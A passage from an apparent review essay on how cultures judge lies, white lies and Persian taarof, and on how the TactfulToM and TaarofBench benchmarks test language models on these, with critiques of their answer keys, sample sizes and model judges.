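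The difference is still hard to dismiss, because the Japanese, Indonesian and Chinese results lean the same way, and one bad translation can't explain all three. Arabic speakers in Mecca give belief the most weight, as Americans do, so the difference isn't simply between the West and everyone else.

### Blame among the Mopan Maya

The anthropologist Eve Danziger found a similar emphasis on falsehood in Belize. According to Adha's account of her 2010 study, she asked Americans and speakers of Mopan, a Mayan language, to judge an ordinary lie, an honest mistake and a statement that the speaker believed was false but that turned out to be true. The two groups agreed about the ordinary lie. In the other two cases, the Americans relied more on what the speaker believed, while the Mopan speakers relied more on whether the words were false and blamed a falsehood even if the speaker didn't know it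 was one.

Mopan Maya speakers routinely talk about beliefs and wishes, so Danziger did not conclude that they fail to notice them. Much like the Yasawan islanders in Fiji, they just don't think a person's beliefs and wishes affect how much that person is to blame. Some told her that when a would-be liar's words come true, God has intervened to prevent a *tus*, or lie.

Danziger's questions were partly about blame, however, and a community can define lying the same way but blame it much less. Penelope Brown reported in 2002 that speakers of Tzeltal, another Mayan language, also decide whether a statement is a lie mainly by whether it is false. But Tzeltal caregivers routinely tell children things nobody expects to be true, and people don't regard lying as especially bad.

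### Speech that nobody vouches for

People normally call a remark a lie only if they assume the speaker was vouching for its truth. Senft (2008), in *The Case*, challenges that assumption for the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, where he has done 40 months of fieldwork. Speakers of Kilivila, the islanders' language, distinguish eight ways of speaking. The everyday one is *biga sopa*, and *sopa* can mean a joke, a lie or a trick. A speaker who sees that a remark has given offence can say it was *sopa*, something he didn't really mean, and a listener who stays offended loses face.

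An islander who wants others to hold him to his words has to say so, with a formula such as "Now I will speak true language!" People seldom do, because a listener who feels insulted by true language may hire an expert in black magic to kill the speaker. In a few settings, including legal disputes and the public counting of harvested yams, everyone assumes that the speech is true.

Senft concludes that truth is generally irrelevant in everyday Trobriand conversation and that Grice's maxim of quality doesn't hold there, but his own transcript suggests a weaker conclusion. In it, some boys aged 6 to 9 argue about who made whom cry in a fight on the beach. One accuses another of lying, and the other replies, "Not at all, you lie!" Senft also thinks that most everyday remarks are probably true. The islanders evidently care about truth when something depends on it, but they seem to differ from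 English speakers in how far they hold someone to a casual remark.

He lived with people and recorded their talk, so his evidence doesn't show how they would score the nurse or the fan. It does suggest that a translator would have trouble asking them, because a yes to a question that used the word *sopa* might mean only that the speaker was joking.

### True statements that mislead

The woman who avoids saying that she saw her ex-boyfriend says nothing false, but she relies on the implicature that a sick man wouldn't have been out on a date. People in all five groups in the table were unsure whether to call this a lie. The story's scores run only from 3.22 to 3.82 across the groups, the narrowest range of any story except the plain lie.

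Reins, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Lying Without Saying Something False*, studied such cases more carefully. In one of their stories, Emma buys a house with money she has inherited and wins the lottery soon afterwards. An acquaintance asks how she could afford the place, and Emma wants to hide the inheritance. Depending on the version, she does one of four things:

- She remarks that winning the lottery lets people buy the houses they have always dreamt of.
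- She says that last year she won the lottery and bought the house, which is true but suggests that the win came first.
- She "admits" that she bought it with her winnings, as if that were already settled.
- She says nothing and shows a photograph of herself in front of the house with a giant lottery cheque.

The researchers compared 300 people in Britain with 136 Russians in Moscow, mostly psychology students, and 97 Russians who mostly lived in the West. Each person read eight stories and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the speaker had lied and that the speaker had misled. They gave a moral judgement first, so they could express disapproval without having to use the word "lie".

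All three groups generally counted the misleading word order, the false "admission" and the photograph as lies. They gave lower ratings to remarks like the one about dream houses, but still counted one of them as a lie. The Muscovites were slightly less inclined than the British to say someone had lied. The difference was clearly significant only for actions such as showing the photograph, where it was a third of a standard deviation. The Russians living abroad rated lies much as the British did.

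Both groups of Russians thought the deceptions less morally wrong than the British did. The Russians abroad therefore agreed with the British about what was a lie, but with the Muscovites about how bad it was. The differences were again small, and age may explain part of them, since the Muscovites averaged 22 years old and the British 35 or 36. The researchers also can't rule out that readers took some of the statements to be simply false, which seems quite likely for Emma's "admission".

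Thalmann and colleagues compared Chinese and German speakers in 2021 and also found close agreement. As Reins and colleagues describe it, both groups mostly said that it was a lie to mislead through ordinary wording, such as saying that some of the children failed a test when all of them did. Both groups mostly didn't count looser hints or misleading actions as lies. But Yeung, Levine and Nishiyama found in 1999 that students in Hong Kong didn't rate leaving information out or being vague as deceptive, whereas Americans in earlier studies did.

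### Whether the lie was acceptable

In 2013, Rong Chen, Chunmei Hu and Lin He asked Chinese and American respondents whether statements in nine stories were lies and how acceptable they were. The Chinese respondents were more likely to call a statement a lie, but also more tolerant of it. Judging their tolerance by their use of the word "lie" would have wrongly suggested that they were less tolerant than the Americans.

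Children across cultures similarly disagree about when a lie is acceptable. In 1997 Kang Lee and colleagues read stories to Chinese and Canadian children aged 7, 9 and 11. In some, a child does a good deed, such as tidying the classroom, and then tells the teacher that he didn't do it. The Chinese children judged this lie more favourably than the Canadians did, and judged a child who truthfully took credit less favourably. Both groups approved of admitting a bad deed and disapproved of lying about it. The researchers attributed the difference to the value Chinese culture places on modesty, which fits well with its appearing only for good deeds.

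Genyue Fu, Lee and others tested children of the same ages in 2007 on lies that help one party and hurt another. Suppose a poor speller volunteers for the class spelling team and the teacher asks a classmate whether she is any good. A lie would help her but hurt the class. Chinese children tended to choose lies that helped the group at an individual's expense, and they judged these less harshly than lies that helped an individual at the group's expense. Canadian children showed the opposite tendency.

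Most children in both countries nonetheless labelled the lies as lies and the truths as truths. The characters who lied knew that what they said was false and wanted someone to believe it, so the children had little reason to disagree about the label. This is consistent with Adha's results, in which the story of the man who denies eating the cake scored above 6.4 in all five groups.

The case for a shared core is therefore strong for statements that have all three parts of the prototype. The evidence for variation comes mostly from statements that have only one or two. Such statements are probably rare in daily life, but they are common in theory-of-mind tests because test designers deliberately separate what a character believes from what is true.

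Adults can differ even over familiar white lies. Giles, Rothermich and Pell (2019), in *Differences in the Evaluation of Prosocial Lies*, showed short English videos to 20 Canadians, 20 Chinese and 20 Germans, all living in Canada. In each scene, an actor replied to a question or remark with a white lie in one version and the blunt truth in another. Viewers rated how polite and socially appropriate the reply was, and said whether they would answer similarly.

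All three groups found the lies more polite, but the Germans rated the blunt truth about one point more appropriate on a five-point scale and more often said they would tell it. The Chinese and the Canadians showed no clear preference, although the researchers had expected the Chinese to favour the lies.

With only 20 people in each group, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. The Chinese and German viewers were also judging Canadian actors in a second language, after no more than two years in Canada. As Giles and colleagues acknowledge, the Chinese viewers may have tried to apply Canadian standards. Adaptation explains the German result less easily, since it should have brought the Germans closer to the Canadians. The German result also means that the same person can answer "Was it polite?" and "Was it appropriate?" differently.

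### The questions most at risk

"Is it a lie?" is a fairly reliable question about the man and the cake, but much less reliable in a false-belief story. If Person 2 in the onion story came back and said the onion was in the bottle, most Americans would call this a mistake, but a Mopan reader might well blame her for it. The question can also be unreliable for polite remarks. Of the 81 Chinese respondents, 44 called the guest's praise of the dull party a lie, 32 said it wasn't and 5 couldn't say. An answer key that accepted only "lie" would mark 37 of them wrong, though they had read that the guest didn't mean it.

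Happé's original question about Helen, whether what she said was true, avoids the disputed word "lie", as does asking what the speaker believed. Someone who blames the nurse can still correctly report that she thought the man was there for his appendix.

Answers to "Was it inappropriate?" are more likely to vary across cultures, because people disagree about it even when they agree on every fact, including what the speaker knew and meant. A German who thinks a friend deserves an honest opinion may see nothing wrong with a blunt remark that a Canadian author has marked as a faux pas. The answer key can also omit remarks that local people find awkward. For example, a child in a Chinese classroom who says "I tidied up" may have said something he shouldn't.

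Readers answer "Why did she say it?" by choosing among motives they find plausible, and those depend on what people around them usually do. This makes the question less safe than it looks, even though it asks about the speaker's mind. An English-speaking author who wrote about a boy who tidied the classroom and then denied it might mark shyness, or fear of being teased, as the correct answer. A Chinese child who answered that one shouldn't boast would be marked wrong.

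## TactfulToM, a test of white lies written in English

Liu and colleagues built TactfulToM to be a larger and harder test of white lies than ToMBench, which has only 20 white-lie stories, none with dialogue. TactfulToM has 100 conversations, averaging about 33 turns each, and roughly 6,700 questions. Several people take part in each conversation, so a reader has to keep track of who heard what.

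### How a conversation is built

Each conversation starts from what the researchers call a triplet: a lie, the truth it hides, and the real reason for telling it. Helen's lie is her thanks, the truth is her disappointment, and the real reason is her wish to spare her parents' feelings.

Four characters know different parts of the triplet. The liar and the accomplice know all of it, the observer knows only the truth, and the target hears only the lie. To keep this knowledge separate, the target and the observer leave and come back at different times. All four chat at first, then the target and the observer leave, and the other two discuss the real reason. The observer returns, hears the truth, and leaves again. Finally, the target comes back and hears the lie.

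The researchers wrote the triplets and had GPT-4o turn them into dialogue. GPT-4o had been poor at spotting white lies in early tests, so the researchers never asked it to write one. They gave it one element at a time, and most parts of a conversation took at least three or four attempts.

The lies fall into five classes:

- **Social evasion (36% of conversations):** getting out of something, such as an invitation.
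- **Mistake hiding (25%):** concealing an error.
- **Confidence enhancement (16%):** for example, telling a girl who dreams of being a musician that she is very talented.
- **Emotional soothing (14%):** for example, protecting someone from the news that her grandmother has died.
- **Imagination preservation (9%):** for example, telling a child that Santa Claus is real.

Two of the five classes of white lie, social evasion and mistake hiding, are meant to benefit the liar as well as the target. The other three are meant to benefit only the target.

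The conversations also differ in how much they reveal about the truth. Suppose someone declines an invitation by claiming to have a reservation tonight. At the first level, the reader learns that there is no reservation. At the second, the reader learns only that the speaker hasn't decided what to do tonight, which casts doubt on the claim without contradicting it. At the third, the reader learns nothing about the speaker's actual plans and has to infer the lie from the speaker's motive.

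### From tracking beliefs to detecting the lie

The questions come from templates and get harder in stages. The easiest cover who discussed a fact, who knows it, and what one character believes about another's beliefs. The next stage uses Happé's two questions, whether the statement was true and why the speaker made it.

The last two types are new. One asks what made the lie possible, and the correct option is always that the liar believes the target doesn't know the real reason. The other repeats the question "Was it true?" and asks the reader to list every character who knows the precise answer. This tests whether a model can tell who could detect the lie.

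The reader has to infer a lot in the one conversation that Liu and colleagues print in full. While Pearl is away on a phone call, Jamey tells Marithza that casual places are nicer than upscale ones, which get expensive. Pearl returns and suggests trying a new Italian restaurant at the weekend. Jamey says that work unfortunately rules it out, but maybe next time. The correct explanation is that Jamey wants to decline politely without making Pearl feel bad about choosing somewhere expensive, and one of the wrong options is that Jamey really has to work.

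Nothing in the conversation rules that out, because a person can dislike expensive restaurants and also be busy on Saturday. Most English-speaking readers would probably still suspect an excuse, since there is little other reason for the conversation to mention Jamey's tastes. But that suspicion is partly an inference about how the test was written.

### How people and models scored

Twelve people, nine recruited online and three graduate students, answered questions about 15 of the conversations. They scored between 87% and 95% on each type of question.

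Liu and colleagues say they tested nine models but name eight: GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and QwQ-32B. They ran some of these twice, once asking for a direct answer and once asking the model to reason step by step first. Adding up the published results for the five classes gives these best scores on three of the questions:

| Question | People | Best model |
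|---|---|---|
| Was what the liar said true? | 92% | 71% (GPT-4o, step by step) |
| Why did the liar say it? | 95% | 75% (DeepSeek-V3, step by step) |
| Who knows whether it was true? | 91% | 33% (GPT-4o, direct answer) |

People answered the first question with yes or no, while the model scores are for a multiple-choice version, so the comparison is rough. No model got both of the first two questions right even half the time. Reasoning step by step didn't reliably help, and it cut GPT-4o's score on the third question from 33% to 7%.

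The scores in the table also depend on the models having answers to choose from. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain the lie in its own words, its score fell from 75% to about 30%, and GPT-4o's fell from 54% to between 17% and 27%. The researchers take this as a sign that models can recognise a kind motive but struggle to come up with one unprompted.

The scoring may account for some of that fall. The researchers matched each free answer to the nearest multiple-choice option by meaning, by shared words, or by using a model as judge, which was DeepSeek-V3 itself. If a model wrote that Jamey claimed to have to work this weekend to avoid hurting Pearl, the answer would be good, but it would share more words with the wrong option about really having to work than with the correct one. People never wrote free answers, so there is no human score for comparison.

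Social evasion lies were the hardest for models to explain. DeepSeek-V3's best score on them was 50%, and no other model did better. Every model got all the questions about imagination preservation right, perhaps because lies about Santa Claus are so familiar. On emotional soothing, the three OpenAI models got all seven questions wrong and every other model got all seven right. This split suggests the questions are near copies of each other, so the result is weak evidence about soothing lies in general. When models had to list who knew whether the statement was true, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both did worse on confidence enhancement and mistake hiding than on social evasion.

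Models also did worse when the conversation revealed less. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 got 79% on "Was it true?" at the first level, 52% at the second and 35% at the third. GPT-4o fell from 79% to 61%. Liu and colleagues conclude that models detect contradictions but have trouble inferring a lie from its motive. That may be right, but the classes aren't spread evenly over the levels, and at the third level a reader can reasonably doubt that the statement was false. Human scores for each level would help separate these explanations, but the published ones combine all the levels.

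All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have published TactfulToM results for newer ones. The nearest substitute is *CogToM*, which tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, in Chinese and English. Most scores on its non-literal items, which include white lies, were between 80% and 95%. But those items are short scenes with four answer options each, and GPT-5.1 helped to write them. When human annotators disagreed with GPT-5.1's answer, the team revised or dropped the item, which could inflate that model's score. Current models would very likely beat the 2025 scores on TactfulToM, but it isn't clear by how much, especially on questions that require free answers or lists.

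### What ties the items to one setting

The researchers worked in Switzerland, Finland and Japan, but they built the benchmark from English-language material. They collected examples of white lies from interviews, social media and other online sources. The characters have American names, and one sample scene is about a Christmas dessert.

The 21 people who checked the conversations came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. All spoke English as their first language and had a degree, and most lived in English-speaking regions. Three reviewers checked each conversation for coherence, safety and whether the white lie seemed authentic. Individual reviewers flagged seven of the 100 conversations, but no conversation drew objections from a majority. This is decent evidence that the scenes seem natural to educated English speakers, but reviewers elsewhere might have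 objected to other scenes.

Names and desserts are easy to change, but the assumption that the target believes the lie is harder to change because it is part of the design. By definition, the target receives only the lie, and the researchers want a reader to infer a deceived character's beliefs from the information that character was given. If Pearl has heard only that Jamey is working, the reader should conclude that Pearl believes it.

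### A declined invitation, question by question

We can use the reservation example to trace this assumption through the questions. Suppose Victor invites his friends Nora, Ed and Kate to dinner at his flat tonight. While he is out of the room, Nora tells Ed that she would rather not go but doesn't want to hurt Victor's feelings. Later she mentions to Kate that she has no reservation anywhere. When Victor comes back and asks if she is coming, she says, "I'd love to, but I have a reservation tonight."

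The middle column below gives the answers that follow from TactfulToM's templates. The last column gives the answers for a community where everyone, including Victor, understands such an excuse as a polite no.

| Question | English answer key | Where everyone hears a polite no |
|---|---|---|
| Was what Nora told Victor true? | No | No, if the question is about the reservation |
| Why did she say it? | To decline without hurting him | The same, or because that is how one declines |
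| What does Victor believe about the reservation? | That she has one | That she may not have one, and is declining either way |
| What does Nora think Victor knows about her reason? | She thinks he is unaware that she would rather not come | She expects him to realise that she may not want to come |
| What made the lie possible? | Nora believes Victor is unaware of her real reason | Nora can rely on Victor to understand her |
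| Who knows whether it was true? | Nora, Ed and Kate | Nora, Ed, Kate and probably Victor |

Under both readings, Victor understands that Nora isn't coming. She refused by implicature, as Tom did when he told Maya about his exam. The readings differ on whether Victor also believes her excuse.

Happé's two questions still work fairly well after the change. The questions about Victor's beliefs don't, and for the one about what made the lie possible, the right and wrong answers may even swap. One of the options marked wrong is that Nora told Victor this because she believed he already knew her real reason. Where everybody uses and recognises the excuse, that option is closer to the truth than the keyed answer. Nora's words spare Victor an open rejection even if they don't fool him.

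The list of people who could detect the lie is less clear-cut, because how much a listener can learn from a conventional refusal depends on how often people mean it literally. If nobody uses the phrase when they have a real reservation, Victor knows as well as Kate does that there isn't one. If people sometimes do, he knows that he has been turned down but not whether the excuse is true. He then doesn't know the "precise correct answer" the question asks for, so the English list happens to be right. But he still hasn't been deceived, so the list no longer shows who could see through the remark.

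A model that answered every question correctly for this community would therefore lose marks on most of the harder questions. It would seem able to follow who heard what but unable to apply that knowledge to the lie, which is what Liu and colleagues conclude about the models they tested. Their conclusion can still be right, since their conversations are in English and most of their human readers gave the answers marked correct. But the same pattern of scores on a translated version could have a different cause.

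### English speakers make polite excuses too

Liu and colleagues call TactfulToM an English benchmark, and they acknowledge that people in some other cultures communicate more indirectly, which may change how they reason about white lies. This is a fair defence of what they built, but it doesn't cover translating the conversations or citing the scores as a measure of how well models understand white lies in general. Because the questions come from templates, a translation would be easy to make, but it would keep the gullible target.

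English speakers also use transparent excuses. Someone who turns down a Saturday night invitation by saying they have to wash their hair doesn't expect to be believed. This means the critic's case doesn't rest on a caricature of blunt English speakers and subtle foreigners, but it also means the benchmark has a problem in English. Pearl responds to Jamey's excuse with good wishes for the weekend's work. A friend who believed the excuse would say that, but so would a friend who saw through it and was too polite to show it, and the answer key counts only the first reading as correct.

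The benchmark also uses similar remarks to get characters out of a conversation. The researchers' long list of reasons for leaving includes having to water the plants and needing to check on something. At a party, many English speakers would take either as a polite excuse to leave. TactfulToM treats them as true, even though it treats Jamey's weekend of work as a lie.

The researchers can reply that they deliberately removed the clues that would let a target see through an excuse. The conversations don't describe anyone's face or gestures, and the characters have no relevant history. For example, Pearl has no earlier occasions to recall when Jamey claimed to be working after someone suggested an expensive restaurant. Without these clues, it is reasonable to assume that Pearl believes Jamey. But friends and relatives usually do have a history, and Liu and colleagues list the lack of one in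 the conversations as a limitation.

Frei, who reran the conversation benchmark FANToM on newer models in 2026, has suggested that tests of this kind may need to examine the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer itself. That would help with TactfulToM, where an answer based on a mistake about who was in the room now gets the same mark as one based on the sensible theory that Pearl probably suspects an excuse but is playing along.

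We can't tell from the human scores how English speakers themselves read these scenes. The scores are high overall, but Liu and colleagues don't break them down by class, and a sample of 15 conversations can include only a handful about social evasion. Finding out whether many people thought Pearl or Victor saw through the excuse would take a larger sample, with separate scores for that class.

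## Taarof, where a refusal may not be a refusal

*Taarof* is a Persian system of ritual politeness that covers offers, refusals, compliments and modesty. In these exchanges, both people know not to take the first answer literally. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Iranian taxi driver who tells a passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner may thank the driver and get out, but an Iranian would insist on paying, perhaps more than once, before the driver took the money.

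An Iranian passenger knows that the driver doesn't mean the offer literally and wants to be paid. Only the foreigner forms a false belief, and the driver loses the fare as a result.

Sadr and colleagues collected 30 forms of taarof from academic and cultural references. People offer the best seat to whoever is senior, let others through a doorway first, play down the presents they give, and hesitate to accept repayment from a friend. If a friend admires someone's bag, the owner may offer to give it to her. But the custom has limits. If an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting in Iran and offers some to the chief executive, a refusal could seem disrespectful.

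An offer of tea more often calls for a refusal, at least at first. *Cultural differences and moral evaluations of lie- and truth-telling* (Shohoudi Mojdehi, 2019) describes a guest who refuses tea she wants, knowing the host will insist and bring her a cup anyway. By convention, a guest refuses about three times before accepting. According to Koutlaki (2002), Persian speakers are unlikely to hear these refusals as a threat to face.

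### What a host learns from "no"

A guest who refuses tea need not deceive anyone, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that in each of two communities, hosts offer tea to 200 guests, half of whom want some. Among the guests who want tea, 5% say no at first in the plain-spoken community and 90% do in the ritual community. Among those who don't want tea, 95% say no in both communities.

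| Invented figures | Plain-spoken community | Ritual community |
|---|---|---|
| Guests who want tea and say no | 5 | 90 |
| Guests who don't want tea and say no | 95 | 95 |
| All guests who say no | 100 | 185 |
| Chance that a guest who says no wants tea | 5% | 49% |

The last figure for the ritual community is 90 divided by 185. Written as probabilities, the same calculation is:

P(wants tea | says no) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

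Before asking, both hosts would put the chance that the guest wants tea at 50%. In the plain-spoken community, a "no" lowers it to 5%, so a guest who refuses tea she wants gives her host a false belief. In the ritual community, a "no" lowers it only to 49%. A guest there who refuses tea she wants knows that her host still has almost no idea whether she wants it, so she says something untrue without causing a false belief or trying to. Her answer resembles the guest's praise for the dull party, which was knowingly false but not meant to deceive.

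The host can find out by asking again. Suppose that on the third offer, 90% of the remaining guests who want tea accept it, along with 5% of those who don't. Of the 185 guests who refused at first, about 99 will still refuse, and 9 of those want tea. A guest who still refuses therefore has about a 9% chance of wanting tea, so the host can reasonably believe her.

### When a guest can still deceive

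A guest can deceive her host with that last refusal. If she wants tea but keeps refusing after most people would have accepted, perhaps to seem undemanding, she leaves the host with the false belief that she doesn't want any, which she could have foreseen.

A guest can also deceive a host who has set the ritual aside. One of the 30 forms that Sadr and colleagues list, from Azar Mirzaei's 2019 thesis on Persian requests, is to reject the ritual in advance to invite a genuine answer. A guest who then says no to tea she wants is much closer to telling an ordinary lie. But a host may also say "no taarof, please" as a formula, so the guest has to judge whether the host means it.

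The calculation assumes that the host knows the local habit. A host who has just moved from the plain-spoken community to the ritual one would take a "no" to mean a 5% chance that the guest wants tea, when the chance is really 49%. This is a misunderstanding if the guest doesn't realise that the host is new, but deception if she does and wants the host to believe her.

People can also use taarof to give a false impression of their feelings. Someone may make a lavish invitation to suggest warmth he doesn't feel, and a listener who knows not to take the invitation literally may still believe the warmth is real. Sincere people, meanwhile, can struggle to be believed. A guest who really is full can't convey this with a single "no" and may have to be quite firm.

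### How children in Tehran and Montreal judged taarof

For a doctoral thesis at McGill University, Shohoudi Mojdehi asked 416 children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11 to judge true and untrue statements. About 180 were Persian children in Tehran, about 180 were Canadian children in Montreal, and about 60 were Persian-Canadian children born in Montreal to Iranian parents. Each child heard 20 short stories set at school and rated what a character said from 1 (very, very bad) to 6 (very, very good).

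In one taarof story, Vanessa admires Emily's new ring. Emily offers it to her and says she doesn't need it any more. Vanessa replies, "Oh, no. Do you really mean it?" Emily says yes, Vanessa can have it. In the true version, a girl in Emily's position apologises and says she loves her ring and wants to keep it.

In the untrue politeness stories, a child says he likes a cake he finds too dry or a watch he finds too big. In the modesty stories, a child tidies the classroom or the schoolyard and then either admits or denies having done it, much as in Kang Lee's earlier comparison of Chinese and Canadian children. The table gives average ratings at ages 5 and 11.

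| Statement | Canadian | Persian | Persian-Canadian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taarof, untrue: "it's all yours" | 4.86 → 5.15 | 4.70 → 5.04 | 4.76 → 5.66 |
| Taarof, true: wants to keep it | 2.54 → 2.33 | 2.36 → 1.14 | 3.94 → 1.86 |
| Politeness, untrue | 1.93 → 5.62 | 1.94 → 5.80 | 2.25 → 6.41 |
| Politeness, true | 1.23 → 1.64 | 1.76 → 1.20 | 4.29 → 1.21 |
| Modesty, untrue: denies the good deed | 1.98 → 2.64 | 1.11 → 4.63 | 1.05 → 3.03 |
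| Modesty, true: admits the good deed | 5.19 → 4.97 | 5.88 → 3.39 | 5.76 → 5.53 |

The modesty results are the clearest. In Tehran, the average rating for denying a good deed rose from 1.55 at age 7 to 4.11 at age 9, while the rating for admitting it went down. The Canadian children's ratings changed much less, and the Persian-Canadian children's ratings ended up closer to the Canadian ones than to those in Tehran. This suggests that children learn the rule from the society around them as well as from their parents.

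The taarof results are harder to interpret because the text of the thesis contradicts its table. According to the text, the Persian children approved of the untrue offer and the Canadian children disapproved. But in the table, the Canadian averages range from 4.64 to 5.15, well on the "good" side of the scale, and are slightly higher than the Persian averages at every age.

The two groups differed mainly in how they rated the true answer. At age 5, both rated the untrue statement about 2.3 points higher than the true one. By age 11, the gap had grown to 2.8 points among the Canadians and 3.9 among the Persians, who had come to judge a girl's truthful statement that she wanted her ring back very harshly.

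The wording of the story may explain why the Canadians approved of Emily. Nobody says outright that she wants to keep the ring, so a child who has never heard of taarof can see her as a generous friend. The same child can dislike the girl in the true version for taking back a present. The ratings therefore don't show what Canadian children think of an offer that both sides know is a ritual.

The published figures also contain errors. The Persian-Canadian average for untrue politeness is 6.41 on a scale that ends at 6, and the thesis has several other impossible averages. According to the abstract, Persian children rate politeness lies more favourably than Canadians do, but the analysis found no overall difference, only a steeper rise with age. One of the "true" politeness stories, as printed, is about a girl who likes her friend's sunglasses and says so. The 11-year-olds' average rating for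 the pair of stories that includes this one was close to "very, very bad", which is hard to explain.

The modesty pattern is still fairly believable because it matches earlier findings from China. The taarof figures support little more than the broad observation that children in all three groups preferred the untrue offer to the true refusal.

### TaarofBench

Sadr and colleagues built TaarofBench to test whether language models can take part in taarof. It has 450 short role-play scenarios. Each is set in Iran, gives the model and the user a role, and ends with a remark from the user that the model must answer. In one scenario, the model is an employee whose boss gets up to pour coffee and asks, "Do you want some coffee?" According to the answer key, the employee should decline at first.

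Custom calls for taarof in 70% of the scenarios and makes it out of place in the other 30%, as it would be for the chief executive offered a traditional tea. The researchers wrote the original scenarios, GPT-4 produced two variants of each, and five native Persian speakers reviewed them all. The main text gives the number of originals as 100, but the appendix gives it as 150. Only 150 originals, with two variants each, would make 450 scenarios in total.

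The team tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, a small version of Llama 3, and Dorna, the same Llama model trained further on Persian text. GPT-4 judged the replies. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. Eleven were native Persian speakers, 11 were heritage speakers (who typically grow up with the language at home in another country), and 11 were non-Iranians.

| Share of replies that fit the custom | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
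|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who hadn't grown up with taarof. Their high scores in the right-hand column are weak evidence that they understand it, because someone who had never heard of taarof and politely accepted every offer would also get most of those scenarios right.

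Models did much better in Persian. When the researchers translated the scenarios, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6% where custom called for taarof, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. Llama 3 and Dorna gained only 11 to 13 points. The English scenarios already mentioned Iran, but removing that mention made little difference to the three larger models. Those models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof but didn't apply it in English, even to a scene in Iran. Testing them only in English would have badly underestimated how well they respond to Persian speakers.

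All the models did best on presents. Sadr and colleagues suggest that this is because people also refuse a present at first in Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette, so the habit is more common in training data. Models had the most trouble making requests and responding to compliments, where they were often polite but too direct. Soft refusals are also common in Indian languages, and VakyArth, a test written from scratch in four of them, includes some.

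### Polite replies that break the custom

To compare politeness with cultural fit, the researchers ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel program that sorts text into four levels of politeness. It rated 84.5% of the replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of the same replies fitted the custom according to the answer key.

In one of these replies, the model thanks a colleague who has offered it food at lunch, says it would love to try some and asks what he has. In another, a student complimented on her handwriting says thank you and adds that she has been practising. Both replies are friendly, but they fail because taarof calls for declining the food at first and playing down the compliment.

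Polite Guard rated these replies correctly, because it rates wording and they are politely worded. Taarof depends more on what a person does with an offer, so "yes, please" and "no, thank you" can get the same politeness rating when only one of them is right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites taarof as a reason not to treat a good score on a Western politeness scale as proof of appropriate behaviour.

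People can also mistake taarof for rudeness. In one scenario, a host has offered chocolate several times to a guest who is full, and then says, "I won't take no for an answer." One non-Iranian participant wrote, "Excuse me? I said no!" By custom, though, the guest is now expected to accept the chocolate, even if they don't mean to eat it.

### What further training changed

On a held-out set of 105 scenarios, Llama 3 initially scored 37.2% where custom called for taarof. Twelve worked examples in the prompt raised this to 57.6%, and training on appropriate replies raised it to 59.0%. The best method was Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. It raised the score to 79.5%, close to that of native speakers.

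The model's score where taarof was out of place also rose, from 63% to 70%, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. Judging by the percentages, though, that was only two more correct answers out of 27.

The replies are less convincing than the scores. In one scenario, two friends are buying popcorn at a cinema and one offers to pay. Before training, Llama 3 suggested splitting the cost. Afterwards it insisted on paying because the friend was "a guest in our home", a phrase of Iranian hospitality that doesn't fit a cinema. The judge accepted this reply.

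The training and test scenarios also draw on the same collection of rules, and GPT-4 both wrote some of the training replies and judged the results. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to match GPT-4's judgments.

### How far to trust the scores

Each group had 11 people, so one unusual person could shift an average by several points. That can't explain the gap of nearly 40 points between native speakers and non-Iranians, but it could explain the small differences between non-Iranians and models. Native speakers' answers also differed from the answer key about 18% of the time. Some speakers were probably careless, and some may have had a reasonable objection to the key.

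Some of the keyed answers are open to objection. In one scenario, a boss in Iran suggests sushi to an employee who is allergic to seafood. The model's reply is marked wrong because it mentions choosing a restaurant without seafood, whereas under the answer key, the employee should at first keep such needs to himself. Many Iranians would surely mention an allergy. In another scenario, a professor at an Iranian university invites students to Thanksgiving dinner, which isn't an Iranian holiday.

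A single rule for each scenario also can't represent a country as varied as Iran, where millions of people speak Azerbaijani, Kurdish or another first language. Five of the 30 forms come from an online cultural guide hosted by an Australian broadcaster, and others from research on Iranians living abroad. Sadr and colleagues acknowledge that the norms will change and that the benchmark records them at only one moment.

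GPT-4, the judge, only had to decide whether a reply met the expectation in the key, which helped keep its own politeness norms out of the scoring. Its judgments matched human labels on 47 of 50 replies, but with a sample this small, the true agreement rate could still be about 84%.

GPT-4 could also be too strict as a judge. In one scenario, a grandfather invites his grandchild to sit in the front of the car. According to the answer key, the better seat should go to the older person. Before training, Llama 3 asked to sit in the back to look at the countryside, and GPT-4 failed it. After training, it asked to sit in the back to avoid taking his seat, and passed. Both replies leave the front seat to the grandfather. The reply that failed might even be more tactful, since the grandfather needn't feel that the child is giving anything up.

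*TARAZ* (Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about model judges. On its short-answer questions about Persian culture, a measure of similarity in meaning agreed with people more closely than model judges did. That measure might not work as well for role-play replies, which are longer and more varied.

All five models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of TaarofBench on newer ones. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) lists TaarofBench among several recent tests of Persian culture and conversation, an area it calls "comparatively underexplored". Current models would probably do much better, since the 2024 models improved so much with a change of language or a dozen examples. It is less clear whether current models apply the custom when someone describes an Iranian scene in English.

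### Etiquette or mind-reading

Sadr and colleagues present TaarofBench as a test of cultural competence and don't claim that it measures theory of mind. Their results suggest that they are right not to. The non-Iranians scored about half as high as the native speakers, but that doesn't show they were half as good at working out what other people think. They mostly didn't know the custom, and some avoided the Iranian reply because it would have felt rude or insincere to them.

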